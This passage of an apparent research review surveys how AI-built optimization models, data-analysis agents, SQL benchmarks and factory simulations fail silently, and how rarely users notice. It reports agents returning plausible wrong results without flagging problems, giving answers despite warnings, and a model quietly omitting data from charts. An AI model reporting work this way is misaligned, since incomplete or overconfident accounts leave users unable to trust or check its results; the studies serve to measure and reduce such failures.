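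In the October 2026 experiment, six sizes of Qwen2.5 (1.5 to 72 billion parameters) each attempted 3,034 problems. ORSMT proved that the mathematics and the code disagreed in 1,905 cases and agreed in 7,867. ReLoop flagged only 181 of the 1,897 disagreements on which it gave a verdict (9.5%). It also flagged 29 of the cases where the mathematics and the code agreed (0.4%).

When the mathematics and the code disagree, the code may be correct, and ReLoop never examines the mathematics, so these figures don't show that it misses nine out of ten wrong formulations. The 0.4% is also hard to reconcile with the 54.9% of correct formulations that Li and Hai's version of ReLoop flagged. Li and Hai applied the threshold rule by itself to every suitable number, while the results in the other comparison are labelled "ReLoop execution", so that comparison may mostly reflect whether the code ran. The toy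 factory is stronger evidence, because ReLoop passed a formulation whose feasible plans demonstrably differed from those in the mathematics.

The mathematics and the code can agree and both be wrong. In a problem about tour packages, both omitted two minimum quality requirements and recommended buying no packages at a cost of zero, while the correct plan cost 16,300. ORSMT can also check formulations against requirements taken from the description, but this again depends on translating the text correctly. In an audit of 654 pairs, it certified 293 and left 232 undecided.

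ORSMT can rebuild the code from the mathematics, or the mathematics from the code. These repairs helped raise the share of matching pairs from 43.2% to 88.2%, but the share that both matched and gave the right answer rose only from 25.2% to 40.2%. More than half of the matching pairs after repair still gave the wrong answer.

### Learned judges

Other systems train or prompt a language model to recognize a faithful formulation. *SemOPT* (2026) generates many candidate formulations and guides the search with a reward model trained to score how well each one fits the description. In September 2026 it reached 72.2% on ComplexOR, 9.2 points ahead of the best alternative. The version of ComplexOR that Zhang and colleagues used has only 18 problems. If SemOPT used the same version, it solved 13, and its lead was less than two problems. Li and Hai describe OptArgus, which has several specialist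 language models look for different types of error.

An AI judge can catch far more errors than a method that proves formulations wrong, though it can't provide proof itself. Li and Hai had DeepSeek-V4-flash judge 5,769 formulations written by a weaker Qwen model. It flagged 96.5% of those with wrong answers, but also 35.6% of those with right answers. In a smaller test, most of its mistaken objections were that the variables should be whole numbers, which the references did not require. Some of these objections might well be reasonable in practice, since a manager can't carry out a plan that calls for 2.7 trucks.

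Li and Hai suggest acting first on the tests' flags, which come with a proof, and treating the judge's other flags as advice. They tried this on 108 planted errors that the tests could in principle detect, with the judge's verdict decided by a vote across five attempts. Both methods caught 62 of the errors, the judge alone caught another 43, and the tests alone caught one.

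## Data-analysis agents and database queries

A data-analysis agent is a language model that works on a question in steps. It looks for relevant files, writes and runs code, reads the results and decides what to do next. Its answer may rest on a dozen intermediate tables that the user never sees, so it can be harder to check than an optimization formulation, which is a single text that a person can compare with the problem description.

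### Normal-looking results from failed runs

Yan and colleagues, who built the RADAR agent, audited the failures of DS-STAR, an agent that repeatedly checks its plan against its code and results. In the September 2026 comparison described earlier, DS-STAR ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and scored zero on 580 of 1,054 tasks from three public benchmarks. In 405 of those runs (69.8%), it returned a normal-looking wrong result without reporting a problem. Only 84 runs delivered nothing. The audit leaves out runs that earned partial credit, so it doesn't count outputs that were only partly wrong.

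In one task, the agent had to place two top-five rankings side by side, much like listing a chain's top five shops by sales next to its top five by visitors. The result should have had five rows, one for each rank. One of the agents that Yan and colleagues compared with RADAR merged the tables without specifying which rows to match, so the software paired every row of one table with every row of the other and produced a well-formed table of 25 rows.

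Every shop and figure in such a table is real, but 20 of the 25 rows pair entries with different ranks. The error affects later steps in ways that are hard to predict. For example, each shop appears five times, so total sales come out five times too high. Average sales stay correct, so checking only the average would not reveal the error.

In another task, an agent joined two tables and kept only the rows with a match in both. One year had no match and disappeared from the analysis. The join ran without an error because this kind of join drops unmatched rows by design.

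### How RADAR checks each step

RADAR's agent must submit each step as one of eight typed operators, which are commands with labelled fields. For example, a `Query` contains a database query written in SQL, the tables it reads and a name for its result, while a `Probe` lists the values in a column. The software that runs these commands saves each one along with observations such as the column names and the number of rows. Although the labelled fields resemble the named properties of a specification, they record what the agent did at each step rather than what the user wanted.

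Before a query runs, RADAR uses fixed rules to check it against these records. For the two rankings, the records show five rows in each table, and the query has no condition for pairing them. RADAR rejects the query and requires the agent either to add a condition or to state explicitly that the query should return every combination. In the test, the agent then paired the entries by rank.

The rule for filters needs stronger evidence. Suppose the column `country` contains only "USA" and "Canada", and the agent filters for "United States". The query would run and find no rows. RADAR rejects it and returns the two values that exist. If the agent had seen only a preview of the first rows, however, the absence of "United States" would prove nothing, so the rule would let the query through. The list of values for column *c* of table *T* counts as complete only if

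0 < *d* ≤ *τ* and |*L*| = |set(*L*)| = *d*

Here *d* is the number of different values in the column, ignoring empty cells, and *L* is the list that `Probe` returned. *τ* is the length of the longest list that RADAR treats as complete. The second condition means that *L* has no repeats and no gaps.

For some possible errors, RADAR only advises the agent. When a filter or join returns no rows, RADAR looks up the relevant values and shows them to the agent. It leaves the decision about what to do to the agent because an empty result can be correct.

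RADAR reduced silent failures from 405 to 289 and runs that delivered nothing from 84 to 24. When Yan and colleagues removed the checks, feedback and automatic repairs, silent failures rose to 377. When they removed the initial exploration, which shows the agent relevant rows and passages from the files before it starts, silent failures rose to 409. Showing the agent its data beforehand therefore prevented at least as many silent failures as the checks, feedback and repairs did.

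### Why wrong scope remained

Wrong scope or selection affected 17.6% of the results that DS-STAR delivered (about 171 tasks) and 15.6% of those that RADAR delivered (about 161 tasks). Errors in transforming data, such as faulty merges, fell from about 120 with DS-STAR to about 38 with RADAR, which accounts for most of the improvement. More than half of RADAR's remaining silent failures concerned scope.

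This may be because the checks compare a step with the data, while the right scope depends on the question. In the email log, for example, the type column contains "transactional" and "promotional". RADAR can reject a filter for "transaction" because no such value exists, but a filter for "promotional" passes. If the agent leaves the filter out, as in the faulty email tool, the rule has no value to look up. By contrast, a merge without a pairing condition is suspicious whatever the question.

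The filter rule also applies only to exact matches on text columns with a short enough list of values, so it doesn't cover a wrong date range or age limit. Yan and colleagues deliberately leave the agent to judge whether the analysis answers the question.

### Warning an agent or withholding the result

A database can also silently ignore a filter that the agent has written. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) tested 15 public research databases that programs query over the internet. When they slightly misnamed a filter, ten of the databases ignored it and returned a success code with the count for all records. In one case, that count was 691 times too large.

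A simple sum exposes this. Suppose an online service holds the email log and ignores a misnamed filter on type. It reports 1,000 transactional emails. The checking software then requests the number of emails that are not transactional, and the service ignores that filter too and again reports 1,000. The two counts should add up to the total of 1,000, but they add up to 2,000. For a request with several conditions, the test is

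*N*(*F*) + *N*(*F*′ and not *C*) = *N*(*F*′)

where *N* is the number of records the service reports, *C* is the last condition, *F*′ is all the conditions before it and *F* is the full set.

The researchers used this test to compare ways of acting on a detected fault. In November 2026 they reported results for seven open models, including Llama-4-Maverick and gpt-oss-120b, on tasks where the service ignored or misapplied a condition:

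| What happened after the test failed | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| No test | 74.0% |
| The agent received a warning | 70.1% |
| The agent received a warning and permission to answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% |
| The software withheld the count | 1.7% |

Many of the agents' wrong answers mentioned the warning, and the agents stated lower confidence, but they still gave the number. Permission to abstain greatly reduced wrong answers on average, though their share still ranged from 0% to 59% depending on the model. Withholding the count reduced wrong answers from 70.2% to 0.5% on three GPT-5.6 models.

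Withholding mostly replaces a wrong answer with no answer. Dip and colleagues estimate that if a quarter of requests had such faults, their system would answer 67% of tasks and get 3.3% of those answers wrong. A simpler check, which rejects any filter name not listed in the database's published documentation, did equally well on nine real databases.

Neither check helps if the agent leaves transactional emails out of its request. The service would correctly count the emails requested, and every sum would add up. RADAR's filter rule would miss this error too, so preventing wrong scope requires a measure that addresses how the agent interprets the question and the data.

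### Telling the model what the codes mean

Necula's Eurostat experiment included such a measure. Earlier sections drew on the runs in which Claude Sonnet 5 had a description of the dataset. In a further condition, the model received only the question, the name of the dataset and the required form of the answer. The full results, from September 2026, are:

| Condition (90 runs each) | Correct | Silent failures among answers that ran | Wrong filters |
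|---|---|---|---|
| No description, one attempt | 25 | 46 of 71 | 39 |
| Description, one attempt | 46 | 23 of 69 | 4 |
| Description, up to three attempts with error messages | 69 | 21 of 90 | 2 |
| Description, up to three attempts without messages | 69 | 18 of 87 | 3 |

Eurostat stores categories such as age groups and units as short codes, and one dataset can hold several versions of a measure. A program that picks total population instead of the labour force still returns a number. A description that listed the relevant codes and their meanings, but no answers, almost eliminated wrong filters.

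When the model received the description, answers in the wrong unit rose from two to seven, and answers in the wrong shape (such as a list instead of a single figure) rose from four to ten. The description probably didn't cause the additional errors. The scoring classified each wrong answer by the first part that failed, so an answer with both a wrong filter and a wrong unit counted only as a wrong filter. If the description led the model to correct the filter, the same answer would then count as a wrong unit.

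Extra attempts helped with visible failures, as described earlier, and the model did about as well without error messages as with them. With error messages, it tried to repair 20 runs, and 14 (70%) ended with an exactly correct answer. Without them, it started afresh in 15 runs, and ten (67%) ended correct. These groups are small, but the two conditions were also even over all 90 runs, with 12 runs correct only with messages and 12 only without. Across both conditions, nine of the 35 retried runs ended as silent failures.

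In *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold* (2026), Chen and Arifuzzaman also found that prevention mattered more than repair. They tested agents that prepare raw data for analysis. The data contain hidden problems, such as mixed units or missing sources, that the agent should mention. Requiring Claude Haiku 4.5 to write a short plan with its goals, inputs and expected outputs, and then checking its work, raised the share of problems it mentioned from 74% to 90% and its average task score from 0.71 to 0.90. Chen and Arifuzzaman attribute 57% of the score gain to the plan and only 6% to retrying after the check. Much of the rest came from accepting answers whose only fault was their format.

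The documentation supplied with data can be wrong. Without the planning step, Haiku 4.5 and the larger Sonnet 4.6 nearly always mentioned units that needed converting, but in 36 of 37 cases they did not mention that the documentation described the wrong file format.

### The same mistake in repeated runs

As earlier examples showed, repeated runs can agree on a misread question. A clinical study found the same problem in statistical analysis. In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (*Journal of Medical Internet Research*, September 2026), Wu, Fu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeat a published analysis of 7,802 eyes treated for macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision. The original researchers' released data and code served as the reference.

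In nine runs, the model received definitions of the outcomes, wrote its own statistical plan and carried it out. The researchers did three independent runs in each of three Claude interfaces (Chat, Code and Cowork). One outcome was the time until an eye could read at least 70 letters on a test chart. The reference analysis of this outcome includes 5,978 eyes, but all six Chat and Code runs and one Cowork run included 5,794.

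A strict inequality, such as "less than", excluded the 184 missing eyes, whereas the reference used an inclusive one, such as "less than or equal to". Seven of the nine runs chose the wrong group of patients, so a majority vote would have chosen it too. The estimated median time was 2.03 or 2.04 years with or without those eyes, so the headline result would not have revealed the mistake.

Most runs agreed because the model used the same default for a boundary the instructions had left open. In nine further runs, the researchers supplied a detailed plan with the eligibility criteria. One run failed completely, and seven of the other eight arrived at 5,978 eyes, according to the study's table.

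The detailed plan explained why the statistical model must not include the number of injections. According to Wu and colleagues, every run that set up the data as the plan described included it anyway. In the reference, eyes that started with vision five letters better reached the 70-letter mark at 1.434 times the rate of others. Four of the eight completed runs came within 0.01 of this ratio, and the other four gave ratios between 1.22 and 1.26.

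In this case the runs shared a fault but produced different results, so comparing them would at least have given a reason to look at the code. Disagreement between runs points to a decision that needs checking, so a run that uses a different method is more informative than a repeat of the same one, as the two Cowork runs with the correct number of eyes suggest.

The quality of the written plan did not predict the quality of the code. In one run, the model's code included the number of injections, which its own plan had excluded. The run with the least specific plan selected the right patients. The plans stated the intended analysis, but nothing guaranteed that the code would follow them, so a reviewer who approved a plan still had to compare it with the statistical formula that ran. The study's reviewers had a validated script to refer to when they did this, but someone with a new question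 wouldn't have one.

Voting has also brought modest gains for database queries. *MCI-SQL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on GPT-4o that writes nine queries for each question and chooses the most common result. On 1,534 questions, voting raised accuracy from 72.0% to 74.5%. If each query had a 72% chance of being right and errors were independent, the majority would have been right about 92% of the time. Most errors therefore recur across the queries. However, some correct answers were counted as errors because the reference answer was wrong, and voting cannot fix those cases.

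### Wrong reference answers for database queries

Those 1,534 questions come from BIRD, a widely used benchmark in which a model translates questions into SQL. People wrote a reference query for each question, and scoring compares its result with the result of the model's query. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) audited 498 questions from a subset called BIRD Mini-Dev and 121 from Spider 2.0-Snow, a benchmark with longer queries. It found errors in 263 of the BIRD questions (52.8%) and 76 of the Spider questions (62.8%).

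An agent using OpenAI's o3 model first searched for errors by running test queries, and people then reviewed everything it flagged. On the BIRD questions they confirmed 83% of its flags. They looked for similar errors elsewhere and added those that an earlier audit had found. The errors fall into four patterns, and one question can have several:

| Error | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow |
|---|---|---|
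| The query does not match the wording of the question | 77 | 37 |
| The query misreads the data or the structure of the database | 152 | 44 |
| The query or the supplied hint relies on wrong subject knowledge | 28 | 9 |
| The question is ambiguous or doesn't state the form of the answer | 78 | 18 |

Many of these are silent failures by people. One Spider question was about utility patents, but the reference query did not filter for them. In a BIRD database of California schools, the `rtype` column separates schools from school districts. The annotators had labelled this column as not useful, so several reference queries about schools included districts. Another reference query treated "K-12" as grades 1 to 12, leaving out kindergarten. All these queries ran and returned plausible results.

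The 52.8% includes ambiguous questions and faults that may not change the result, so it is not the share of wrong answers. When Jin and Zhu corrected a random sample of 100 questions from BIRD's larger development set, 48 needed some change and 41 needed a new query. In MCI-SQL, Wang and colleagues separately corrected the whole development set and changed 412 of its 1,534 questions (26.9%). They kept the original query whenever a better one gave the same result, which partly explains their lower figure.

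Wrong references distort a score in both directions. Let *a* be the share of questions a system answers correctly, and suppose this share is the same whether or not the reference is right. Let *e* be the share of wrong references, and *s* the share of those on which the system repeats the annotator's mistake. Then

measured accuracy = (1 − *e*)*a* + *es*

If 40% of a benchmark's references are wrong, a perfect system scores 60%. A system that is right on 80% of questions and repeats 5% of the annotators' mistakes would score 50%, the same as one that is right on 70% and repeats 20% of the mistakes.

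Jin and Zhu ran 16 open-source systems from the BIRD leaderboard on their 100-question sample before and after correction. On average, 16.4 of a system's answers changed from wrong to right, and 8.0 changed from right to wrong. CHESS's accuracy rose from 62% to 81%, moving it from seventh place to a tie for first. SFT CodeS-15B's accuracy fell from 56% to 52%. On two of the questions it lost, it had made the annotators' mistake of counting repeated entries more than once. The rankings before and after correction were only weakly correlated (0.32).

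Some of these changes came from clearer questions, because the researchers also rewrote 19 questions and 17 of the accompanying hints. For CHESS, though, only the reference query changed for 12 of the 26 answers that became right. CHESS had answered 11 of those 12 correctly from the start, since its queries matched the corrected references.

The effect of correction also depends on the system. On the 412 questions that Wang and colleagues corrected, the accuracy of MCI-SQL with a single query rose from 44.7% to 65.8%, while the accuracy of the model Arctic-Text2SQL-R1-7B rose only from 42.0% to 43.9%.

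When developers tune a system to a benchmark's references, they can build the benchmark's mistakes into it. MCI-SQL has a rule that calculates age by subtracting the year of birth from the current year. Jin and Zhu list this formula among the errors in the BIRD benchmark, because it makes everyone a year too old until their birthday. A system that follows the rule gains points wherever the reference uses the same formula, but it gives its users wrong ages.

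Comparing the queries as well as their results has the same weakness. In August 2026, Dutta and Moharir had Claude Haiku 4.5 answer 100 BIRD Mini-Dev questions. When it wrote SQL directly, 20 answers were right, but 11 of those came from queries that failed the study's checks, which included a comparison with the reference query. When it first wrote a structured statement of the filters, joins and measure, 24 answers were right, and 11 of those again came from queries that failed. Some of these right answers may have been lucky matches like those described earlier. But about half of this benchmark's questions have faults, so other rejected queries may have been better than the references.

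Jin and Zhu used a method that can expose such lucky matches by changing the data so that the queries return different results. One question was about the slowest third lap in the French Grand Prix, and the reference query sorted the lap times as text. In text order "11:00" comes before "2:00", so an eleven-minute lap ranks as faster than a two-minute one. The existing data contained no lap that long, so the faulty query still returned the right driver. When the researchers added an invented driver with an 11-minute lap, only a query that treated the times as numbers could find the slowest lap.

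## Factory simulation models built by agents

Unlike a database query, which describes existing records, a factory simulation predicts how a plant would run. Often the plant hasn't been built yet, so there may be no recorded result to check the prediction against.

### What a factory simulation computes

Discrete-event simulation represents a factory as a series of events, such as a part arriving or a machine finishing a part. Nothing changes between events, so the clock jumps from one to the next. Suppose a machine needs 4 minutes per part, and parts arrive at minutes 0, 3 and 10. The second part waits until minute 4, when the machine finishes the first. The machine finishes the second part at minute 8, stands idle until minute 10 and finishes the third at minute 14. It was busy for 12 of the 14 minutes, so its utilization is 86%. In a real study, software draws the arrival times, processing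 times and breakdowns at random, runs the model many times and averages the results.

Factory simulation models support decisions such as how many machines, workers and shifts a factory needs and how large its buffers (the spaces where parts wait between machines) should be, according to Law's textbook chapter *Simulation of Manufacturing Systems* (2013). *History and Perspective of Simulation in Manufacturing* (McGinnis and Rose, 2017) adds decisions about how to control the flow of jobs, such as the order in which a machine takes them. Simulation results can also feed directly into investment decisions. *Discrete Event Simulation for the Investment Analysis of Offshore Wind Manufacturing Processes* (Lamas Rodríguez, Taracido López and colleagues, 2021) uses simulations to calculate the net present value of investments in two offshore-wind cases.

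A factory simulation can get throughput (the number of jobs finished) right and the time each job spends in the system badly wrong. Law models a machine that is out of order 10% of the time. If it runs for nine hours on average and then needs an hour of repair, a job spends an average of 35.1 minutes in the system. If breakdowns are ten times as frequent and repairs take a tenth as long, the average is 10.3 minutes. If the analyst leaves out breakdowns and just slows the machine by 10%, the average is 5.6 minutes. Throughput is almost the same in all three models, at 1,909 to 1,915 jobs a week, so checking only throughput would not reveal which one is right.

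### How the SimuLean study judged a model

SimuLean is an open-source 3D factory simulator designed for AI agents. An agent builds a model using commands that add a machine, connect it to a buffer or set its processing time. Fixed software then builds the simulation from the resulting configuration.

*Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira, November 2026) reports how well agents used discrete-event simulation on 18 tasks. The tasks ranged from a single machine to two real production lines, and some asked the agent to change an existing model or find the best way to divide buffer space. The researchers wrote a reference model for each task, fixed the criteria for a valid model before the main runs, and set four tasks aside while designing the agent's commands. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 attempted each task three times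 in each condition, without human help.

Separate software ran the finished model 100 times and compared the results with 100 runs of the reference, without relying on the agent's own report. Throughput and utilization had to be within 5% of the reference, and waiting times and numbers of waiting parts within 15%. Because results vary between runs, the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference had to lie within the margin. A model with throughput 3% too high and an interval from 1% to 6% would fail.

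Opus built valid models in 93 of 108 attempts (86%) across two versions of the agent interface, and Sonnet did so in 43 of 54 attempts with the later version. The full set of 243 attempts also included Sonnet runs on some tasks with the earlier version, and runs with parts of the interface removed. In total, 207 attempts produced valid models, 30 failed silently, and six ended when the agent reached its limit on how much text it could process.

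SimuLean has an execution check that builds the model, runs it briefly and rejects it if an error occurs or the parts stop moving. The check rejected none of the 216 attempts that included it. Agents could run their models and read the errors as they worked, so they probably fixed any visible failures before they finished.

### The 30 silent failures

| Mistake | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Operator counted as busy during a break | 15 |
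| Demand doubled a second time | 9 |
| Wrong time unit | 3 |
| Priority rule added that the task did not contain | 2 |
| Forklift handling different from the description | 1 |

The most common mistake occurred in a task where an operator served two stations and took breaks. The agents paused the stations during breaks but not the operator. If a part was in process when a break began, the operator stayed assigned to it, and SimuLean counted the break as working time. As a result, the operator's utilization was reported as 0.94 instead of 0.88. Throughput and queues were still correct because the stations did stop during breaks.

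Suppose a shift lasts 480 minutes, including a 30-minute break, and the operator works for 422 minutes. Utilization is 422/480, or 88%. The faulty model adds the break to the working time and gives 452/480, or 94%. If the company halves the break and the operator does the same work, the correct figure stays at 88%, but the faulty one falls to 91%, wrongly implying that a shorter break made the operator less busy.

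With the shorter break, the faulty utilization would be less than 4% above the reference, so the model could count as valid. Some of the 207 models counted as valid may therefore contain mistakes that changed the results too little for the comparison to catch.

The definition of utilization also matters. In the invented shift, the operator works for 422 of the 450 minutes on duty, which is also 94%, so a manager who leaves breaks out of the calculation would expect that figure. For comparison, Opus did six of the tasks from scratch in SimPy, a Python library for simulation. All 18 attempts were valid, compared with 15 of 18 in SimuLean, where all three failures were the operator error. However, the SimPy instructions defined utilization as time "busy working on a part", which almost rules out that error, so the comparison doesn't show that writing code is safer.

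The nine failures involving demand were partly due to ambiguous instructions. Demand was described in the task as having "doubled", but the simulation model supplied with the task already included the increase. Both AI models doubled it again in every attempt. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira suggest asking the agent to list ambiguities before it builds anything, though they did not test this.

Two of the attempts with the wrong time unit treated minutes as hours, so the throughput they reported was 60 times too low. They still gave the same best division of buffer space as the reference, so a manager who needed only the buffer sizes would have got the right answer.

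### What the behavioural checks caught

The researchers then wrote eight behavioural checks that need no reference model. One tests whether parts reach the exit, and another whether any appear or vanish on the way. A third tests whether a worker or other resource is busy while the station it serves is stopped. A fourth applies Little's law:

*L* = *λW*

Here *L* is the average number of parts in the factory, *λ* is the number arriving per hour and *W* is the average number of hours each part stays. If ten parts arrive per hour and each stays for half an hour, the factory should contain five parts on average.

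The checks flagged 16 of the 30 silent failures and 21 of the 207 valid models. The check on stopped stations found all 15 operator errors without a false alarm. The other failure flagged was a model with the wrong time unit, which the Little's law check caught by chance. Little's law can fail over a short run of even a correct model, because many parts are still waiting when the run ends. The same effect caused most of the false alarms. The check on stopped stations would have done better alone. The researchers wrote the checks after seeing the failures, so the result shows that a check can catch a known mistake but doesn't show how often it would catch a new one.

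The misread tasks went undetected because a simulated factory with too much demand still conserves its parts and obeys Little's law. The model is internally consistent but describes a different factory from the one requested. As with optimization models, tests of its behaviour alone cannot reveal this, so someone has to compare the model with the request.

Checking a simulation's code against the request can go wrong if a language model interprets the request. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, found that 41% to 60% of the runnable physics simulations written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Flash violated an expert reference. When they checked code against a model's interpretation of the request, some models changed correct code to match a wrong interpretation.

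In a further test, Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira planted 45 defects in correct factory models. The build-and-run check caught four, each a missing connection that stopped a production line. The behavioural checks caught 11, and comparison with the reference caught 32. The behavioural checks found nothing that the other two methods missed, so at least nine defects escaped all three. Some of these may have had little effect on the results, but the misses are another reason not to assume that a "valid" model is free of mistakes.

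Behavioural tests can reveal more when they target the change a user asks about. *Reproducing History Is Not Enough* (Abdul-Muumin, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation program that a language model wrote from records of loan applications. Every applicant in the records took exactly one day to complete a form. The program reproduced the records perfectly but ignored the recorded durations and always assumed one day, even when asked about an applicant who finished in one second. The paper's software, Vouch, lengthens another applicant's form-filling time and checks that the output changes.

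In a study reported in November 2026, programs written by Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 gave 277 wrong answers (4.4%) across loan, pharmacy, computing and manufacturing tasks. None of the wrong answers concerned manufacturing. When programs were required to reproduce the recorded history, 207 of the wrong answers remained. Vouch left only five, but it also withheld 7.1% of the correct answers. All 277 wrong answers followed a correct reading of the question, so the study provides little evidence about misread requests.

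### The error in the published workshop model

Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira also gave Opus the much larger task of modeling a workshop that welds the steel joints of jackets, the lattice foundations of offshore wind turbines. Experts had already published a model of it, built in the commercial simulator FlexSim. Opus received a description of about 2,400 words, covering 13 operators, a welding robot, four overhead cranes and two rail carts. It modeled the workshop several times in SimuLean and in SimPy.

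| Model | Working days per jacket |
|---|---|
| Published model | 4.84 |
| Six SimuLean models, first description | 4.86 to 5.12 |
| Three SimPy models, first description | 5.11 to 5.14 |
| Published model after correction | 4.98 |
| Nine new agent-built models, revised description | 4.96 to 5.00 |

The three SimPy models followed the description literally and agreed with each other, but all were about 6% slower than the published model. A mistake by one agent would not explain that, so the researchers checked the published model stage by stage and found that it reserved the wrong crane while workers fitted pieces of tube to a joint. The workshop's target was one jacket every five working days. The published model met it with a little slack, at 4.84 days per jacket, but the corrected model met it in only about half of the simulated runs.

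The agreement between the agents' models was useful here because an independent model gave different results. The difference did not show which side was wrong, and it took a separate investigation to find the crane error.

The close agreement at the end is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers had written the first description from the published model, so it contained the same crane error. When they corrected the description, they also changed two material-handling rules to match how the published model ran. The SimPy models then became faster, while the corrected published model became slower, so the crane correction alone may not explain the agreement. One of the researchers had also helped build the published model and had prepared the description, so the SimPy models and the published model were not fully independent. Their agreement also does not show that a real workshop would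 perform this way.

Before the correction, matching the published figure would have been a poor test of a model. The SimuLean models closest to that figure came from agents that had reported simplifying some of the rules. Three other agents had grouped similar assembly beds into one station, and their models were about 3% slower. All six models were internally consistent and came with plausible reports, so someone who saw only one could not have told that the results varied.

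A second model does not have to cost much. For the first description, a SimPy run took about 14 minutes and cost about $2, while a SimuLean run took about 100 minutes and cost about $39.

### What a record of commands shows

With the later version of the interface, Opus and Sonnet used only domain commands in 105 of their 108 benchmark attempts. Each simulation model built this way has a record of every step, similar to the typed operations that RADAR saves in data analysis. A reviewer could find the command that doubled demand, see that the starting model already included the increase, and correct that one value.

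The operator error would be harder to find. The record would show a break for each station but none for the operator, so the reviewer would have to notice the missing command and know how SimuLean handles a paused part. The researchers suggest that work calendars for teams of operators would remove this source of error.

In *From Manufacturing Event Logs to Simulation* (November 2026), Reider, Döring and colleagues had agents running on Qwen 3.6 27B build simulations from the event logs of a small model factory. They reported that the simulations had accurate settings for individual processes but still had errors in throughput and in how long jobs took to pass through the factory. This was partly because the agents misinterpreted how the logs cut off at the start and end of the recording period. A reviewer who checked each setting separately could have missed these errors.

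The commands did not make the models more accurate. On the nine simpler tasks, Opus built 24 valid models in 27 attempts with the domain commands, and 25 in 27 when it wrote code that called the same simulator. The commands do let a reviewer read a configuration instead of a new program, but the configuration can still be long. The workshop models built from the revised description had between 87 and 402 elements, with up to 61 rules for how they react to each other. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira did not test whether engineers find more mistakes by reading a configuration than by reading code.

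## Whether users notice wrong charts and analyses

Most of the researchers who found the errors described so far had a reference, the code or a list of planted faults to check against. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a chart usually has only the chart and a few lines of text. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 put people in roughly that position and recorded what they noticed.

### Novices making charts with ChatGPT

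*Vibe Visualizing* (Lee, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 people aged 18 to 30 who had no training in data analysis and no experience with charting tools, including Excel. Each used ChatGPT for three tasks with a small dataset about films or cars, such as showing a film investor which genres perform better. They could ask as many follow-up questions as they liked, and after each task they wrote three to five insights.

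The 60 sessions produced 178 charts (175 in an earlier version of the paper). The researchers judged 22 of them unusable, because a reader could conclude nothing from them, and another 20 less usable, because they allowed little or only trivial interpretation. ChatGPT did not point out a problem in any of these 42 charts. Participants still rated their confidence at 3.73 out of 5 on average and their satisfaction at 3.93.

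Most of the unusable charts among these 42 had faults that anyone could see, such as a broken box plot or a mass of overlapping marks, so the 42 charts are not a count of silent failures. Participants noticed some of these faults and tried nine times to repair an unusable chart, but eight attempts failed.

Participants rarely looked for hidden errors. In the 60 sessions, the researchers found only three attempts to verify the data, mostly by asking for an equation or how ChatGPT had combined the values. Several participants trusted a chart because ChatGPT had followed their instructions or because the chart looked clear. At least seven of the 20 participants expressed doubts about ChatGPT, but most did not act on them. Of the 11 factually wrong insights participants wrote down, ten came from poorly designed charts and none from copying ChatGPT's text.

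The study gives no detection rate because finding errors was not part of the participants' task. The results are also hard to tie to a particular model, because the paper names the subscription, ChatGPT Plus, but not the model, and cites the ChatGPT website as it stood in March 2026.

Lee and colleagues then sent the opening request of each session to Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, without any participants. Neither model produced an unusable chart, while ChatGPT had produced four for the same requests. But Claude often left out data without saying so, including film genres with few films and cars listed with zero horsepower. Some of these omissions may have been sensible, but a user could not have judged them without knowing about them. As models make fewer ugly or broken charts, users will see fewer signs that something is wrong with the analysis.

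### The mean against the total

Two participants received line charts of film budgets and box-office gross over the years. The charts had almost the same design, but their lines followed different patterns because ChatGPT had plotted the mean per film for one participant and the total per year for the other. Neither participant had chosen which measure to use.

With some invented numbers, the two lines can even move in opposite directions:

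| Year | Films in the data | Total gross | Mean gross per film |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 10 | $500 million | $50 million |
| 2005 | 6 | $420 million | $70 million |
| 2010 | 4 | $360 million | $90 million |

Between 2000 and 2010, the mean rises by 80% but the total falls by 28%, because the number of films falls by 60%. The total is the number of films times the mean, so it becomes 0.4 × 1.8 = 0.72 times its original value. An investor would conclude that films are a declining business from the totals alone, or a growing one from the means alone.

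The arithmetic is correct in both charts. The mean suits a question about what a typical film earns, and the total suits a question about the size of the industry. For this task, the researchers had listed the mean or the median as the ideal choice. The total can also fall just because the dataset lacks recent films, as with the missing energy reports described earlier.

A title such as "Gross by year" fits both charts, and a user who sees only one has nothing to compare it with. A specification with a named property for aggregation would show the choice in one word. A fixed default would have made the two charts consistent, though not necessarily right. Flint, the chart language described earlier, adds up revenue by default, so both participants would have seen the total.

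### Business users who were told to look for mistakes

*Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025) surveyed ten marketing and sales professionals who, unlike the novices, were given good reason to suspect errors. They had no professional experience in programming or data science but used marketing data at work at least once a month. Llama-3.1-70B, now a very old model, had written and run code for eight tasks, using 27 weeks of sales data from an invented TV company.

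Participants read a plain-language description of the methods and results, not the code. The researchers had checked the description against the code and corrected any errors. Every task carried a highlighted warning that the AI often makes mistakes. Participants had to restate the AI's method in their own words and then list its shortcomings. The three who did best received a $6 bonus on top of their $8 pay.

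They identified 79 flaws between them, and about 40% of the flaws could be spotted without technical or marketing knowledge. But many flaws were found by only one person, and participants did not reliably detect any of them. Some that could have led to a bad decision escaped everyone. The results for four of the tasks show the range:

| Task | Flaw in the AI's answer | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
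| Find the best price between $800 and $1,200 | It tested only $1,000 | 5 of 10 |
| Explain sudden peaks in sales | It ignored holidays | A minority |
| Choose marketing levels that maximize sales | It considered only levels the company had used before | Nobody |
| Add variables that help predict sales | It left out useful ones | Nobody |

Participants were better at spotting a wrong step than a missing one. A description of a method lists what the AI did, so if the AI ignored holidays, the description has no sentence about holidays for participants to question.

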